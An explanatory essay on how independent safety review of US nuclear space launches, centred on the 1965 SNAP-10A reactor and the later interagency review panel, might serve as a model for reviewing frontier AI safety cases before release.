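# Independent safety review before nuclear launches as a model for AI release decisions

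## What are nuclear launch reviews and AI safety cases?

The United States launched SNAP-10A, a small nuclear reactor, on a satellite on April 3, 1965. It is the only reactor the country has put into orbit. Ground controllers sent the start-up command 3.7 hours after liftoff, and the reactor supplied about 500 watts of electricity for 43 days. *SNAP Reactor Overview* (Voss, 1984) traces the shutdown to a failed voltage regulator elsewhere on the spacecraft. The reactor is still in orbit and should stay there for thousands of years.

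Atomics International, the company that designed and built the reactor, had to set out in writing what accidents could happen and how they might affect people on the ground. Sandia Corporation, a nuclear weapons contractor with its own laboratory, did separate safety work. In a report on its first re-entry flight test, Sandia describes itself as prime contractor for the "independent safety evaluation" of nuclear power systems in space, which included ground tests, flight tests and its own assessment. Both companies worked for the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that promoted and regulated nuclear energy at the time, and the Commission wanted the reactor to fly.

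A similar arrangement is now under discussion for artificial intelligence, in which a developer would have to convince a separate reviewer before releasing a system that could do great harm. A handful of companies build AI models that can do a very wide range of work, and several have published policies for handling catastrophic risks from those models.

People close to the space reactor program thought independent safety review was worthwhile, though safety was only part of their reasoning. Voss advised any future program to keep an independent safety analysis effort because it would raise confidence in the results. Shockley (2023), in *Literature Review*, a survey of launch safety for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), cites a 1963 speech by James Ramey, one of the Atomic Energy Commissioners, on what a joint review by several agencies might achieve. Ramey listed public safety,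 public confidence, administrative efficiency and the retention of capable employees. He also worried that such a panel might be too strict for anyone to get a practical device built, and that it might not be independent enough of the agency sponsoring the mission. Both worries apply to AI with little change, as does the problem that a review can raise confidence without catching any errors.

### Nuclear power in space

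Most spacecraft run on solar panels, which are of little use where sunlight is weak or disappears for long stretches. Panels fail in the far reaches of the solar system, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Navigating Space Nuclear Safety*. The instruments that Apollo crews left on the Moon faced the long and very cold lunar night. By Shockley's count, the United States launched 32 missions with nuclear power sources between 1961 and 2020, and all except SNAP-10A used radioisotopes to make electricity or keep equipment warm.

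A radioisotope generator uses thermocouples to turn some of the heat from a decaying material, usually plutonium-238, into electricity. The material decays at a steady rate without a chain reaction, and the process cannot be switched off. Half of the plutonium remains after almost 90 years. The alpha particles it emits cannot get through skin, so the danger comes from inhaling or swallowing the plutonium. The engineer's main problem is keeping the fuel sealed through an explosion, a fire or a fall from orbit.

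A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in a chain reaction. Criticality is the state in which that reaction sustains itself. The fresh uranium-235 in an unused reactor poses little radiation hazard, but an accident that brought the core to criticality at the wrong moment could release a burst of energy and radiation. Once the reactor has run, the fragments of split atoms left in the core are intensely radioactive.

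Shockley collects figures that show how differently the hazard builds up in the two devices. SNAP-9A, a radioisotope generator of the early 1960s, held about a kilogram of plutonium-238 with an activity of 17 kilocuries (the curie is a unit of radioactivity), nearly all of it present from the day of fueling. The safety report for SNAP-10A estimated that the reactor's inventory would peak at nearly 200 kilocuries, but only after a year at full power, and would fall below 0.1 kilocuries within a couple of years of a shutdown at the three-year mark. Curies are a poor guide to harm across different materials, and a 1963 comparison rated SNAP-10A the lesser biological hazard of the two for the same 900-year orbit, provided that the reactor had no accidental burst of criticality, shut down within eight years and burned up completely on re-entry. The timing matters for a launch because designers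 can keep a reactor almost free of radioactivity until it reaches a safe orbit, which they cannot do with plutonium-238. SNAP-10A carried automatic systems that blocked start-up before it reached that orbit.

For both devices, people lose control of the power source at launch. On the pad it sits in a known place, where people can inspect it, repair it or take it off the rocket. After ignition it may be exposed to burning propellant, struck by debris or hit the ground at high speed, and the accident can happen anywhere under the flight path. Before the 1965 flight, according to an Idaho National Laboratory history, planners had to consider the possibility that the rocket would fail and the reactor would fall into the ocean. Even a successful launch into Earth orbit ends in re-entry, though perhaps not for centuries. For the Mars Science Laboratory, the rover mission that left in 2011, analysts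 found that the early minutes of launch dominated the total risk. A launch can be refused only before it happens, when refusal costs money and delays the mission.

### Analysis, evaluation and review

The vocabulary of launch approval is easy to mix up, and Shockley pins down three of its terms.

Safety analysis examines what harm a nuclear power source could do and how likely that harm is. The designers usually carry it out, and it has to cover the rocket and the planned route because those largely determine what an accident would look like. The analysts list possible accidents, estimate the odds of each, and work out how the power source would respond. From that they estimate the source term, which is the amount and form of radioactive material that would escape. Then they model where air and water would carry the material, who would be exposed, and how many people would fall ill. All of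 this goes into the safety analysis report, which was called the safeguards report in the 1960s.

Safety evaluation examines the developer's safety analysis rather than the device itself. Historically, a group drawn from several government agencies has done this work. The group writes a safety evaluation report that notes any numbers it disagrees with and any topics it finds treated too thinly. Shockley notes that evaluators have sometimes run their own calculations to confirm the developer's findings.

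Safety review covers the entire process, from planning the launch until the sponsoring agency and the launch authority, the official who may approve or refuse the launch, have read the safety evaluation report. Shockley also uses the term for the interagency group's own activities, which is closer to everyday usage. Independent review is narrower. It means that people who did not build a system, and who do not answer to those who did, examine the argument that it is safe.

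For about half a century, the Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Panel (INSRP) conducted the evaluations. The government formed a new panel for each mission, the last for the Mars 2020 rover. A 2019 presidential memorandum, NSPM-20, replaced these panels with a standing body, the Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Board (INSRB).

### Frontier AI and the safety case

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it covers keep changing. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) use a similar British government definition and acknowledge that the term has critics. They focus on catastrophic risk, which they define as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

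They use "deployment" to mean giving certain users access to a system or putting it to work on real tasks, and they stress that it comes in degrees. A developer can release a model to people outside the company by offering it through an online service that the developer controls, or by publishing the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. Internal deployment is use inside the company that built the model, and it often begins before any public release. Buhl and colleagues think a safety case could also inform the decision to deploy internally, and even the decision to start training a model. An AI developer may therefore pass several points at which somebody could reasonably ask for a safety argument, whereas a rocket has one obvious point, before launch.

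A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The idea developed in the energy, petrochemical and transport industries, where developers had long shown that a product was safe by showing that it followed the design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that rules gave developers little reason to think through the safety of their own systems, which safety cases required them to do.

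According to Buhl and colleagues, the defining feature of a safety case is that it argues for an outcome. A list of good practices or a set of test results qualifies only with an explanation of why it shows that the risk is acceptable. They also distinguish a safety case, which covers one system in one setting, from a safety framework, which is an AI developer's policy for assessing and reducing risks across all its frontier models. A safety case must also justify the framework. For example, if the framework treats models below some capability threshold as safe, the safety case must explain why they are.

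The safety analysis report for a nuclear launch closely resembles a safety case, but it mainly estimates possible accidents, their odds and the injuries they could cause. In a safety case, the developer also claims that the risk is low enough, and everyone else responds to that claim. For a launch, that judgment falls mainly to the official who signs off on it.

Buhl and colleagues name nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles among the industries that already use safety cases. A nuclear power station is a loose precedent for a launch, since it stays in one place and regulators can inspect it repeatedly. The parallels between a launch and an AI release are inferences from government mission records and the writings of AI developers, their reviewers and outside researchers, so each parallel needs its own defense.

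### Arguing, checking and deciding

Before a dangerous system goes ahead, someone argues that it is safe, someone may check that argument, and someone decides to proceed. Discussions of "oversight" tend not to distinguish these jobs, which makes it hard to see what a given reviewer can do.

| Job | Nuclear launch under the INSRP | Frontier AI, as Buhl and colleagues describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Argue | The sponsoring agency and its contractors, in a safety analysis report | The developer, in a safety case |
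| Check | The INSRP, in a safety evaluation report | A reviewer inside or outside the company |
| Decide | The White House science office or the President | The company's board or a regulator |

The launch process explicitly separated checking from deciding. *SP-100 Program Space Reactor System and Subsystem Investigations Safety Program Review* (Harty, 1983), a contractor's guide to the process a new space reactor would have to go through, states that the panel makes no recommendation for or against launch. Agency heads read the panel's evaluation, the agency flying the mission asked the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for approval, and some requests went on to the President. Shockley adds that the panel's report did not weigh benefits. On paper, the panel had no power to stop a launch, even if it found an analysis badly wrong.

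In practice, the line between reviewing and deciding was probably less sharp. Harty reports that the panel wrote its report once its members were satisfied with the final safety analysis, which suggests that dissatisfied members could at least cause delays. Shockley also cites a 1984 paper according to which designers received risk targets and the panel settled the acceptable levels during its final review, a role close to deciding.

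AI companies can combine the jobs in more ways. Buhl and colleagues allow for a reviewer inside or outside the company, and note that a regulator may both review and decide. When a company regulates itself, its own staff can write the safety case, a second internal team can check it, and the board can approve it. Such a check might still catch mistakes, but it would not be independent review.

The same institution can check the safety argument for one launch and write the argument for another. Sandia was the checker in the 1960s. Decades later, in remarks transcribed by Federal News Network, a Sandia manager described leading the team that wrote a mission's main safety analysis report while the INSRP carried out its own evaluation. An AI testing firm could also switch roles from one contract to the next, so it matters each time whose argument the firm is working on and for whom.

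### Reviewing an argument and testing a system

Reviewers can also check in different ways, which find different faults. They can examine the developer's argument, including its assumptions, its arithmetic and any accidents it leaves out, or they can test the system itself.

Engineers fired the plutonium modules used in later radioisotope generators into concrete at 52 meters per second, and no fuel escaped. Anyone who doubted the result could repeat the test. A reviewer of the safety argument would ask how fast a module might be moving after a launch explosion and whether debris might damage it before it hit the ground, because the argument could be wrong on these points even if the test was flawless. Space missions also depend heavily on argument because, as a manager in the nuclear program pointed out in 1963, engineers test under simulated conditions and the hardware that actually flies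 goes up untested.

Recalculation falls between the two. The reviewer redoes the calculations without touching the device. On the panel for Galileo, the Jupiter probe launched in 1989, one specialist group judged parts of the safety analysis inadequate and built its own models, including one for people eating contaminated seafood. Harty expected about 1,200 scientists and engineers from government, laboratories and universities to help review a future reactor, with independent calculations and tests wherever the panel asked for them.

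In AI, outside testing and outside review are easy to confuse because both are called external scrutiny. Suppose a developer argues that a model is safe because it fails every test of some dangerous skill. An outside tester can rerun the tests or try to draw out the skill in other ways. A reviewer asks whether failing those tests shows that the model lacks the skill, and whether the developer chose the right skills to test for. In the sample safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch, the developer's evidence includes a report from external red-teamers, who attack a model to expose its weaknesses. These red-teamers have tested the system, but that does not mean anyone independent has reviewed the argument their findings support.

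## What did SNAP-10A have to show, and who checked it?

SNAP-10A could have harmed the public in three ways. In a launch failure, the core could accidentally go critical and expose anyone nearby to a burst of radiation. After months of operation, the reactor could fall back to Earth and its fuel could burn up in the atmosphere, scattering radioactive particles. Or the fuel could survive the fall and land in one piece, still radioactive, where people might find it.

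The main protection against all three was to leave the reactor off until it reached a high orbit. A failed launch could then spread little radioactivity unless the accident itself started the reactor, and nearly all the radioactivity that built up in orbit would decay over the centuries before the satellite came down. If the satellite came down early, the designers wanted the reactor to break open high in the atmosphere and the fuel to burn into fine particles, because they preferred thinly spread fallout to a radioactive core on the ground.

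### Could a crash start the reactor?

The core was a thin-walled steel can about 23 centimeters across and 41 centimeters long, packed with 37 rods of uranium and zirconium hydride. On its own, it lost too many neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. A beryllium jacket, called the reflector, sent escaping neutrons back into the can. Turning four drums in the jacket inward started the reactor.

*SNAP 2/10A Ground Test Program, Phase I* (Belson, 1963), an Air Force report on the first accident tests, describes the precautions against an early start. Pins locked the drums in the outward position, and removable blocks filled the gaps that the drums would turn into. A metal band held the reflector on against compressed springs. Heat, blast or impact would break the band, and the springs would then throw off the reflector, leaving a bare core that could not go critical.

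Water defeats this protection because it reflects neutrons too. Physicists measure how far a core is above critical in dollars. Above one dollar, the core is prompt critical. The chain reaction then no longer depends on the small share of neutrons that arrive late, and power can shoot up within milliseconds. According to Harty, a SNAP-10A core without its reflector measured about $6.40 when surrounded by water, and water inside the can would have added an estimated $7.20. An addendum to the 1965 safeguards report also found that immersion could cause prompt criticality.

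For shipping, engineers put the core in a sleeve that combined empty space with neutron-absorbing material, which kept it subcritical even when flooded. The filler blocks protected crews working around the reactor on the rocket, as long as no water got inside the can. But the crews removed the blocks before launch, and Harty acknowledges that none of these devices would help if the rocket failed and dropped the reactor into the sea.

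The engineers therefore looked for a core that would be safe in water with nothing attached. They could add rare-earth elements such as gadolinium, which absorb neutrons much more strongly once water has slowed them down. Or they could reshape the core so that beryllium would make it critical and water would not, but this would make the reactor heavier and shorten its life. They preferred the rare earths and settled on two candidate mixtures, but Harty does not mention either being used in the reactor that flew.

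If water could start the core, the best hope in a crash was that the core would break apart first. Scattered rods cannot go critical, and unused uranium is not much of a radiation hazard. Engineers want the opposite from a radioisotope generator, whose fuel must stay sealed.

Atomics International tried to make the reactor vessel fragile. In three series of tests, engineers dropped 22 steel vessels onto concrete from about 30 meters, the minimum height of a reactor on top of its rocket. They cut grooves in the walls of some so they would split. The grooves helped, but Harty concludes that a vessel of this steel was hard to break up without major changes to it and the core.

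Full-scale tests were no more encouraging. In 1962, rocket sleds at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico drove four dummy reactors into tanks of water at 130 to 182 meters per second. The reflector tore off every time, but the rods stayed close enough together that a real core could still have gone critical. An impact with concrete at 171 meters per second did shatter the can and scatter the rods. When Sandia later drove a dummy into packed soil at the speed it would reach in a long fall, the can survived with one small opening and the rods hardly moved.

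Phillips Petroleum Company ran the SNAPTRAN tests in Idaho to find out how bad an accidental reactor start would be. Two of the three tests destroyed their reactors. Some accounts also list SNAPTRAN-1 as destructive, but Harty describes it as a series of power bursts that left the reactor intact.

SNAPTRAN-3, on April 1, 1964, simulated a fall into water. A real core, surrounded by a neutron-absorbing sleeve, sat in a flooded concrete tank. An explosive device pulled the sleeve off at about 27 meters per second, which put the core $3.60 of reactivity above critical. The fuel reached roughly 980 to 1,090 degrees Celsius, hydrogen pressure broke up the fuel rods, and the core flew apart, ending the chain reaction. The burst released about 32 megajoules, roughly the energy of 8 kilograms of TNT. In SNAPTRAN-2, the control drums turned inward and added $5.05 of reactivity. The resulting burst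 released about 47 megajoules and melted a significant part of the fuel.

The melting determines how much radioactivity escapes. In furnace tests, fuel rods in their metal cladding released 0.2 percent of their iodine and less than 0.01 percent of their cesium after hours at about 1,090 degrees. Harty takes that temperature as the highest the fuel would reach in a burst and says that, without these tests, analysts would have overestimated the hazard by several orders of magnitude.

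That reading is fair for a core that falls into water, but not for one whose drums swing inward. Clad samples that melted in the furnace released all their iodine and at least 70 percent of their cesium. The samples had also cooled for weeks before the furnace tests, so the tests missed the short-lived isotopes that make up most of the radioactivity just after a burst. A core with no operating history contains only the fission products of the burst itself, which limits the harm in either case.

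### Would the fuel burn up?

If the reactor had run for a year, its fuel had to be destroyed during re-entry. *Re-entry Flight Demonstration Number One (RFD-1)*, Sandia's flight test plan by Erickson, Hegge and colleagues, gives the sequence the designers wanted. Heat would break the band and release the reflector at an altitude of about 91 kilometers. The can would melt open at about 85 kilometers, and the rods would leave it at about 79. The rods would then melt and disperse between roughly 67 and 30 kilometers.

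Each step depended on the one before. A reflector that stayed on could shield the core from the heat. It could stick because it would have spent a year close to the hot can in a vacuum, where bare metals can weld together. In tests of 5,000 and 10,000 hours, uncoated steel and beryllium stuck so firmly that pulling them apart tore out large amounts of beryllium. A thin graphite coating largely prevented this. Wind-tunnel tests on half-scale models showed that the rods would probably weld to each other and to the plate above them, which could hold the bundle together.

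Ground facilities could not reproduce all the conditions of re-entry at once, so in the first half of 1963 Sandia launched a full-size dummy reactor on a NASA Scout rocket from Wallops Island, Virginia, in a test called RFD-1. The rocket climbed to about 150 kilometers and sent the dummy back into the atmosphere near Bermuda, where cameras on the ground and in aircraft could record it. Switches and temperature sensors on the dummy were meant to show when each part came off.

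The test had major limitations, which the plan attributes to the difficulty of controlling and instrumenting a true orbital re-entry and to shortages of time and money. The dummy held no fuel but carried twelve simulated fuel rods on the outside, in four groups with different wall thicknesses. Each group contained a different tracer element that would flare in a recognizable color once the wall burned through, so the timing of the flares would show how fast the material was burning away. The flight path was steeper than that of a decaying orbit, and the planners aimed for at least partial burn-up of the rods.

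Sandia and the developer drew different lessons from the flight. *Re-entry Flight Demonstration Number One (RFD-1)* (Klett, Hysinger and Robertson, 1964), Sandia's report on the break-up, found good agreement between the observations and calculations rerun with the path and air density measured on the day. It then used the method to predict what would happen in a real orbital re-entry, which nobody had tested. Harty reports that the reflector separated as predicted but that the measured heating rates did not fit the standard theory, which led to an intensive new study of heating in thin air. The dummy evidently broke up much as planned, but the theory needed work before anyone could rely on it for a different flight path.

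It was less certain that the fuel itself would burn up. Erickson and colleagues had warned that air friction alone would probably not burn up the rods completely in an orbital re-entry, so burn-up would depend largely on the heat released when uranium, zirconium and hydrogen reacted with air. Harty judged that later laboratory tests matched the models well, given the uncertainties, and concluded that burn-up would nearly eliminate the hazard from SNAP-10A, since fallout would not exceed the dose limit unless at least one whole core came down on each square mile.

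For SNAP-8, a larger reactor in the same family, the analysts found that the can would probably not melt open early enough for the fuel to burn up. This is some evidence that the calculations could give an unfavorable result for a design, though it doesn't show that the calculations for SNAP-10A were right.

### Why did Sandia repeat some of the tests?

Several organizations produced the evidence, and Sandia's part varied from test to test.

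| Tests | Who ran them | Sandia's part |
|---|---|---|
| SNAPTRAN reactor bursts | Phillips Petroleum | Monitored the planning, execution and results |
| Critical configurations and release of fission products | Other contractors | Monitored the planning, execution and results |
| Phase I fire, explosion and impact tests, 1962 | The Air Force, using Atomics International's dummy reactors and instruments | Repeated or extended some of them afterward |
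| Phase II follow-up tests | Sandia | Planned and ran them |
| RFD-1 re-entry flight | Sandia, with a NASA rocket and Atomics International's dummy reactor | Designed the experiment with the developer and analyzed the results |

Atomics International was involved in almost every part of Phase I except running the tests. It set the detailed requirements, supplied the instruments and was to do the final analysis. At the company's request, the Air Force canceled one of the fourteen planned tests, a second high-speed concrete impact, because the first had thoroughly destroyed the reactor.

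Belson acknowledged that several tests did not settle whether a crash might start the reactor. To work that out, analysts had to know where the drums and the reflector were throughout each crash, and few of the tests recorded this. In a drop onto the tail end, the drums and reflector tore loose inside the surrounding structure, where the cameras could not see them. The contractor had not thought timing instruments necessary. In a drop onto the side, film showed one drum making a full turn before it broke away. Belson could not rule out criticality in either drop. For the high-speed impact on concrete, he could not say whether there would have been a nuclear burst before the core broke up.

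Other tests failed for more ordinary reasons. The reactor's coolant was a liquid alloy of sodium and potassium, which reacts violently with water. When the crew opened the coolant lines underwater, the reaction burst the tank and the water drained away. Belson called the result inconclusive. In the explosion test, the blast destroyed the pressure gauge before it took a reading. The Air Force had calculated a pressure of 890 pounds per square inch, while Harty's later summary gives 400. In one water-impact test, excess voltage erased the strain data. Belson wanted a position sensor on each drum, a wire across the band to show when the band broke, and one clock for all the recordings.

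Sandia designed Phase II to fill these gaps. The repeated coolant test produced two explosive pulses and then a slow rise in pressure, none of which damaged the can. The first pulse came later than the calculated peak of a nuclear burst in a submerged core, so the chemical reaction could not be counted on to break the core apart in time.

Sandia also tested the explosive charges that released the drum locks. If a fireball set them off while the reactor was falling to the pad, the drums might be unlocked when it landed. Sandia exposed six charges to intense heat for three seconds, and none fired. Ignition took 8.7 seconds, long enough for the reactor to reach the ground with its drums still locked.

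Sandia decided not to repeat the explosion test immediately. Colp, a member of Sandia's staff, wrote in *Aerospace Nuclear Safety Ground Test Program* that the earlier test probably provided little useful data. Nobody had properly measured the pressures inside the fireball of a rocket exploding on its pad, so even a better-instrumented test might not have reproduced them. Sandia planned to put gauges on existing missile pads to measure the pressures in any accidental explosions.

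This is the clearest benefit of having a second laboratory in the program. Atomics International had accepted instruments that could not settle the main safety question, and Sandia had the facilities to try again. The Air Force deserves part of the credit for publishing the gaps.

### Did anyone have to prove the launch safe?

The officials responsible for the program described a looser standard for approving the SNAP-10A launch than popular accounts do. Those accounts say that nobody could approve it without proof that the reactor would pose no serious threat under any circumstances. The officials' talks appear in Sandia Corporation's *Proceedings Aerospace Nuclear Safety* (1964), the record of a conference held in Albuquerque in October 1963, a year and a half before the launch.

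Atomic Energy Commissioner James Ramey told the conference that safety standards had to balance low, acceptable risks against benefits. If "absolute safety" were the requirement, he said, the activity would have to stop. F. K. Pittman, director of the Commission's Division of Reactor Development, called safety paramount but asked his audience to accept a risk in proportion to the benefits. He dismissed "Zero use equals zero risk" as a trivial solution. Another speaker quoted Edward Welsh, head of staff at the National Aeronautics and Space Council, who had told Congress in 1962 that space work called for "reasonable safety measures, not absolute safety objectives."

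Ramey and Colp also used stronger language, which may be where the popular version came from. Ramey closed by reaffirming a policy that the public should be "well protected against all hazards." Colp called for every possible effort to keep people safe "regardless of the location and condition of the aerospace unit." Both men committed to considering every accident and working hard on each one, but neither promised that every accident would be harmless.

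The reactor could not have met a standard requiring proof that no accident could do serious harm, because the developer's tests had shown that a core could go critical after hitting water. The safeguards report gave probabilities for accidents, which would have been irrelevant under that standard.

Harty shows how this kind of accounting worked in a study of how to dispose of reactors from orbits that would last less than 50 years. Analysts estimated the average number of people per mission who would receive too much radiation. The estimate was 0.36 if the reactor came down at random and burned up, and 0.0036 if it was first boosted to a higher parking orbit, with burn-up as the backup. Even with the boost, about one person would be overexposed for every 280 missions, on average.

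In practice, the developer had to identify the possible accidents, estimate their odds and consequences, and support the estimates with tests where it could. Senior officials had to find the remaining risk acceptable. As of October 1963, according to Ramey, nobody had established a formal process for reviewing nuclear systems in space. Pittman described the review of the SNAP-9A radioisotope generator, which had just flown, as an informal effort among agencies. He said the review had left some questions unresolved and that some people would still see a small risk until experiments backed up the experts' judgment.

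### How separate was Sandia?

The Commission's Division of Reactor Development approached Sandia in the second half of 1961, and the program began in March 1962. Colp lists its four jobs as basic research, ground tests, flight tests and an independent assessment of every nuclear power source meant for space. Sandia already tested weapons for the Commission and had its own laboratories and a test range, so it did not need to borrow the developer's equipment or accept the developer's data without checking it.

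Sandia was separate from Atomics International in that it had not designed the reactor and had no need to defend the design, but the two worked closely together. Colp describes safety reviews in which Sandia's staff met with a power source's designers from the earliest stages and suggested changes. *Re-entry Flight Demonstration Number One (RFD-1)* (Erickson, Hardee and colleagues, 1964), a report on the vehicle that carried the dummy reactor, lists among Sandia's tasks designing the experiment with Atomics International, predicting the outcome and comparing the result with the prediction. Early advice can prevent mistakes that would be expensive to fix later, but it also means that the reviewer assesses a design or test it helped to shape.

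The separation between reviewer and developer was weakest in funding. Sandia drew up budgets for its own ground tests, and the Commission bought rockets specifically for safety flights, so the reviewer didn't have to ask the developer to pay for an awkward experiment. But the Commission funded both the development and the review. Its Division of Reactor Development, whose job was to get reactors built, hired Sandia and received its safety assessments. Pittman had set up the division's nuclear safety group within his own staff. Sandia met the usual definition of an independent reviewer, because it had not built the system and did not answer to the company that had, but it did answer to the agency that wanted the system built.

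One reason Pittman gave for choosing Sandia was that groups with no part in developing a system could present to the public "a degree of objectivity and independence which is readily accepted." He added in a footnote that actual safety depended on the designers, not on those who tested their work. He ended his talk by promising every effort to reduce the "safety barrier" to using nuclear power in space. A reviewer working for Pittman's office could find faults, but would report them to people with strong reasons to see the program continue.

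Sandia's tests on SNAP-9A show what could follow. In early 1963, its engineers struck heated fuel capsules with granite and steel targets to see whether the fuel would stay inside. The capsules survived end-on and side-on blows at well above the expected speed. When flat granite hit one at 45 degrees, however, the capsule ruptured at 84 meters per second, close to the predicted speed of a fall. Sandia used the results in its assessment and sent that to the division. The satellite flew that year all the same. The decision may have been reasonable, since a launch failure and a bad angle of impact would both have to occur, but the laboratory that found the weakness had no power over what happened next. (Another SNAP-9A burned up on re-entry in 1964 after its launch failed.)

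Ramey had already seen the Commission's two duties, promotion and safety, conflict. In 1956, as he recalled it, the Commission went against its own safety advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, over a planned power reactor in the Midwest, then refused to publish their report until Congress's atomic energy committee and some labor unions asked questions. Congress responded by requiring public hearings and publication of safety reports, and by giving the advisers a permanent basis in law.

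Ramey concluded from this history that decisions about safety in space should rest with people "not under pressure to compromise safety in order to achieve developmental goals." Reviewers should probe the sensitive points and judge whether the developer's staff were competent, but he did not expect them to redo the developer's work. Because he had doubts about an interagency panel, he also wanted a separate group with the standing of the Commission's own safety staff and advisory committee. He wanted the staff and committee to keep a role in the more important launches. So even his remedy left much of the checking inside, or close to, the agency promoting the technology.

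Others at the conference worried about too much independence. Harold Finger, who managed nuclear propulsion for both NASA and the Commission, said that outside reviewers looked only at emergency countermeasures and hardly ever at whether the system would work. He feared a review whose only purpose was to find something else to study and refuse permission until someone had studied it. Added safety devices could also make the basic system less reliable. Finger had a program to protect, but he had a point, because the people building the hardware understood it best.

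Congress eventually split the Commission's two roles. Shockley explains that the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Commission, gave civilian regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and gave development and promotion to a predecessor of the Department of Energy.

### What happened to the reactor?

The launch went well, so the protections against a crash never had to work. The electrical fault ended the reactor's run after 43 days of a planned year, so it never built up as much radioactivity as the safeguards report had allowed for.

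In November 1979 the satellite began to shed pieces. Trackers have followed about 50 of them, and a later radar study found evidence of at least 60 more, each less than 10 centimeters across. Nobody knows the cause, though a collision is possible. Some radioactive material may also have come off.

Estimates of how long the main body will stay in orbit range from about 1,000 years to about 3,800. Harty reports that even 50 years could be enough for a reactor that had reliably shut down, so the difference has little bearing on safety. The fragments are harder to account for, because light debris tends to lose height faster than a heavy satellite, and the burn-up analysis for SNAP-10A assumed that the reactor would come down attached to its spacecraft.

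## How is a nuclear launch approved today, and who decides?

Who approves a nuclear launch depends on who is launching and what is on board. For most US government missions with a large nuclear power source, the head of the agency flying the mission decides. The White House decides on the riskiest missions and on any reactor that runs on something other than low-enriched uranium. The Secretary of Transportation licenses commercial launches. Reviewers from several agencies examine the safety analysis for the larger government missions, but they don't approve launches or recommend for or against them.

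### How the rules developed

In 1961 the White House mainly wanted advance notice of nuclear launches. NSAM-50, a memorandum from the National Security Adviser, reserved the President's right to announce them. In 1963 the Kennedy administration issued NSAM-235, which required that a review of any large experiment that might harm the environment be sent to the President's science adviser. It covered all kinds of scientific and technical experiments, which may be why Ramey could still say in October 1963 that nuclear systems in space had no formal review process.

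The Atomic Energy Commission, the Department of Defense and NASA were running an interagency review panel by 1968, and by 1972 officials were calling it the Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Panel (INSRP). No rule required the panel until 1977, when PD/NSC-25, a directive from the Carter White House, formally established it. The directive made the Departments of Energy and Defense and NASA permanent members and invited the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to observe. The President kept the power to approve any launch carrying more than a fixed amount of radioactivity. According to Shockley, that amount was 20 curies for the more toxic groups of materials, a tiny fraction of what SNAP-9A had held.

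The Clinton administration revised the directive twice. The 1995 revision changed the thresholds, added the Environmental Protection Agency to the panel and made the NRC a technical adviser. The 1996 revision ended the panel's formal duty to report to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Neither revision is public, and the earlier memoranda and directives were not public when presidents issued them, so for most of the panel's history outsiders had trouble finding out exactly what rules it worked under.

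### From the first safety report to the launch decision

In the late 1970s, the safety analysis report had three versions, each issued at a set point in the design. *Recommended Agency Plan for Nuclear Safety Evaluations of Future Space Programs* (Minogue, 1978), a staff paper for the NRC's commissioners, gives the schedule. A Department of Energy contractor issued the preliminary report within 90 days of choosing a design concept. It described the design, the ways it could fail and the possible consequences. The updated report came within 60 days of the design freeze. The final report came about a year before launch and included test results. The INSRP then wrote its safety evaluation report.

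Because the reports were spaced out, reviewers could object to the preliminary report while the design could still change. By the final report, a serious objection would probably mean new calculations or a delay.

For Galileo, the panel's report went to NASA and the Departments of Energy and Defense. Both departments had to endorse NASA's request before it could go to OSTP, so either department could presumably have blocked it, but the panel could not. NASA also had to prepare an environmental impact statement, which the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) lists as a separate part of the approval process.

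Minogue writes that the INSRP judged whether a mission's benefits justified its risks and advised the agency on whether to launch. But Harty, writing five years later, says that the panel made no recommendation, and Shockley agrees. Minogue may have misunderstood the panel's job, since he was writing four months after PD/NSC-25 for an agency that had taken no part in launch reviews since 1975. Or the panel may have had a larger role in its early years and given it up.

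The panel had one coordinator from each member agency, usually from a safety or inspection office. From Galileo to Mars 2020, five subpanels did the technical work:

- Launch Abort
- Reentry
- Power System
- Meteorological
- Biomedical and Environmental Effects

The panels' members came from government, national laboratories, universities and industry. In 1995, the panel had 50 reviewers on file and recorded 17 meetings, according to *Lessons from Improving Multiagency Coordination of Launch Approval for Nuclear Material* (Helton, 2025), a talk by NASA's acting member of the current board.

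At least one of the three member agencies usually had no stake in the mission under review. The coordinators told Congress in 1986 that they saw themselves as serving OSTP rather than their own agencies. But the membership list from that hearing showed that most subpanel members worked for some branch of the three agencies, and the Department of Energy supplied the power sources, so none of the three could offer an entirely outside view.

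### Should the nuclear regulator join the panel?

The NRC could have supplied that view, but its staff worried that joining the panel would compromise it. The argument had started inside the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1972 David Gabriel, who ran the Commission's space nuclear division, proposed taking its regulatory staff out of launch reviews. He granted that they offered an independent review from a somewhat different perspective. But he wrote that they lacked aerospace expertise, that the INSRP already reviewed the same issues, and that the staff might appear to endorse radiation exposures above the limits they enforced elsewhere.

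The commissioners let the regulatory staff keep participating, with restrictions. The staff could examine radiological and nuclear risks but could not help weigh them against a mission's benefits, and they could not work on defense missions. Their participation ended in 1975, when the law Congress had passed to break up the Commission took effect.

In December 1977 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended that the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) take part in launch evaluations. Minogue's paper set out three options.

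The NRC could stay out, but then nobody would provide a third-party review, and some panel members had direct interests in developing or using the systems they reviewed. It could become a full member, which would give it the closest and most efficient working relationship with the other agencies, but Minogue thought membership would compromise the NRC's independence and involve it in the decision to fly. The third option was to send an observer, who would attend meetings, ask questions and offer comments. The NRC staff would then send their own report to OSTP. This would cause some delay, because the NRC would reach its position only after the panel had.

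Minogue recommended observing the panel and advised against duplicating its entire review, which would require specialist staff for work that came up only occasionally. Reviewing selected issues would take about 20 person-months over two or three years, and the budget included nothing for it.

An independent observer can have little effect. In 1986 NASA's coordinator told Congress that the NRC's observer attended meetings consistently but stayed passive. The NRC became more active in the 1990s, when it agreed to work on the panel and its subpanels for Cassini, the Saturn probe. NSPM-20 then made the NRC a full member of the new board, which Minogue had advised against. Membership probably reduces the NRC's independence less than he feared, because the board does not weigh benefits and the NRC flies no missions of its own. But the current rules do not provide for the separate report to the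 White House that he wanted.

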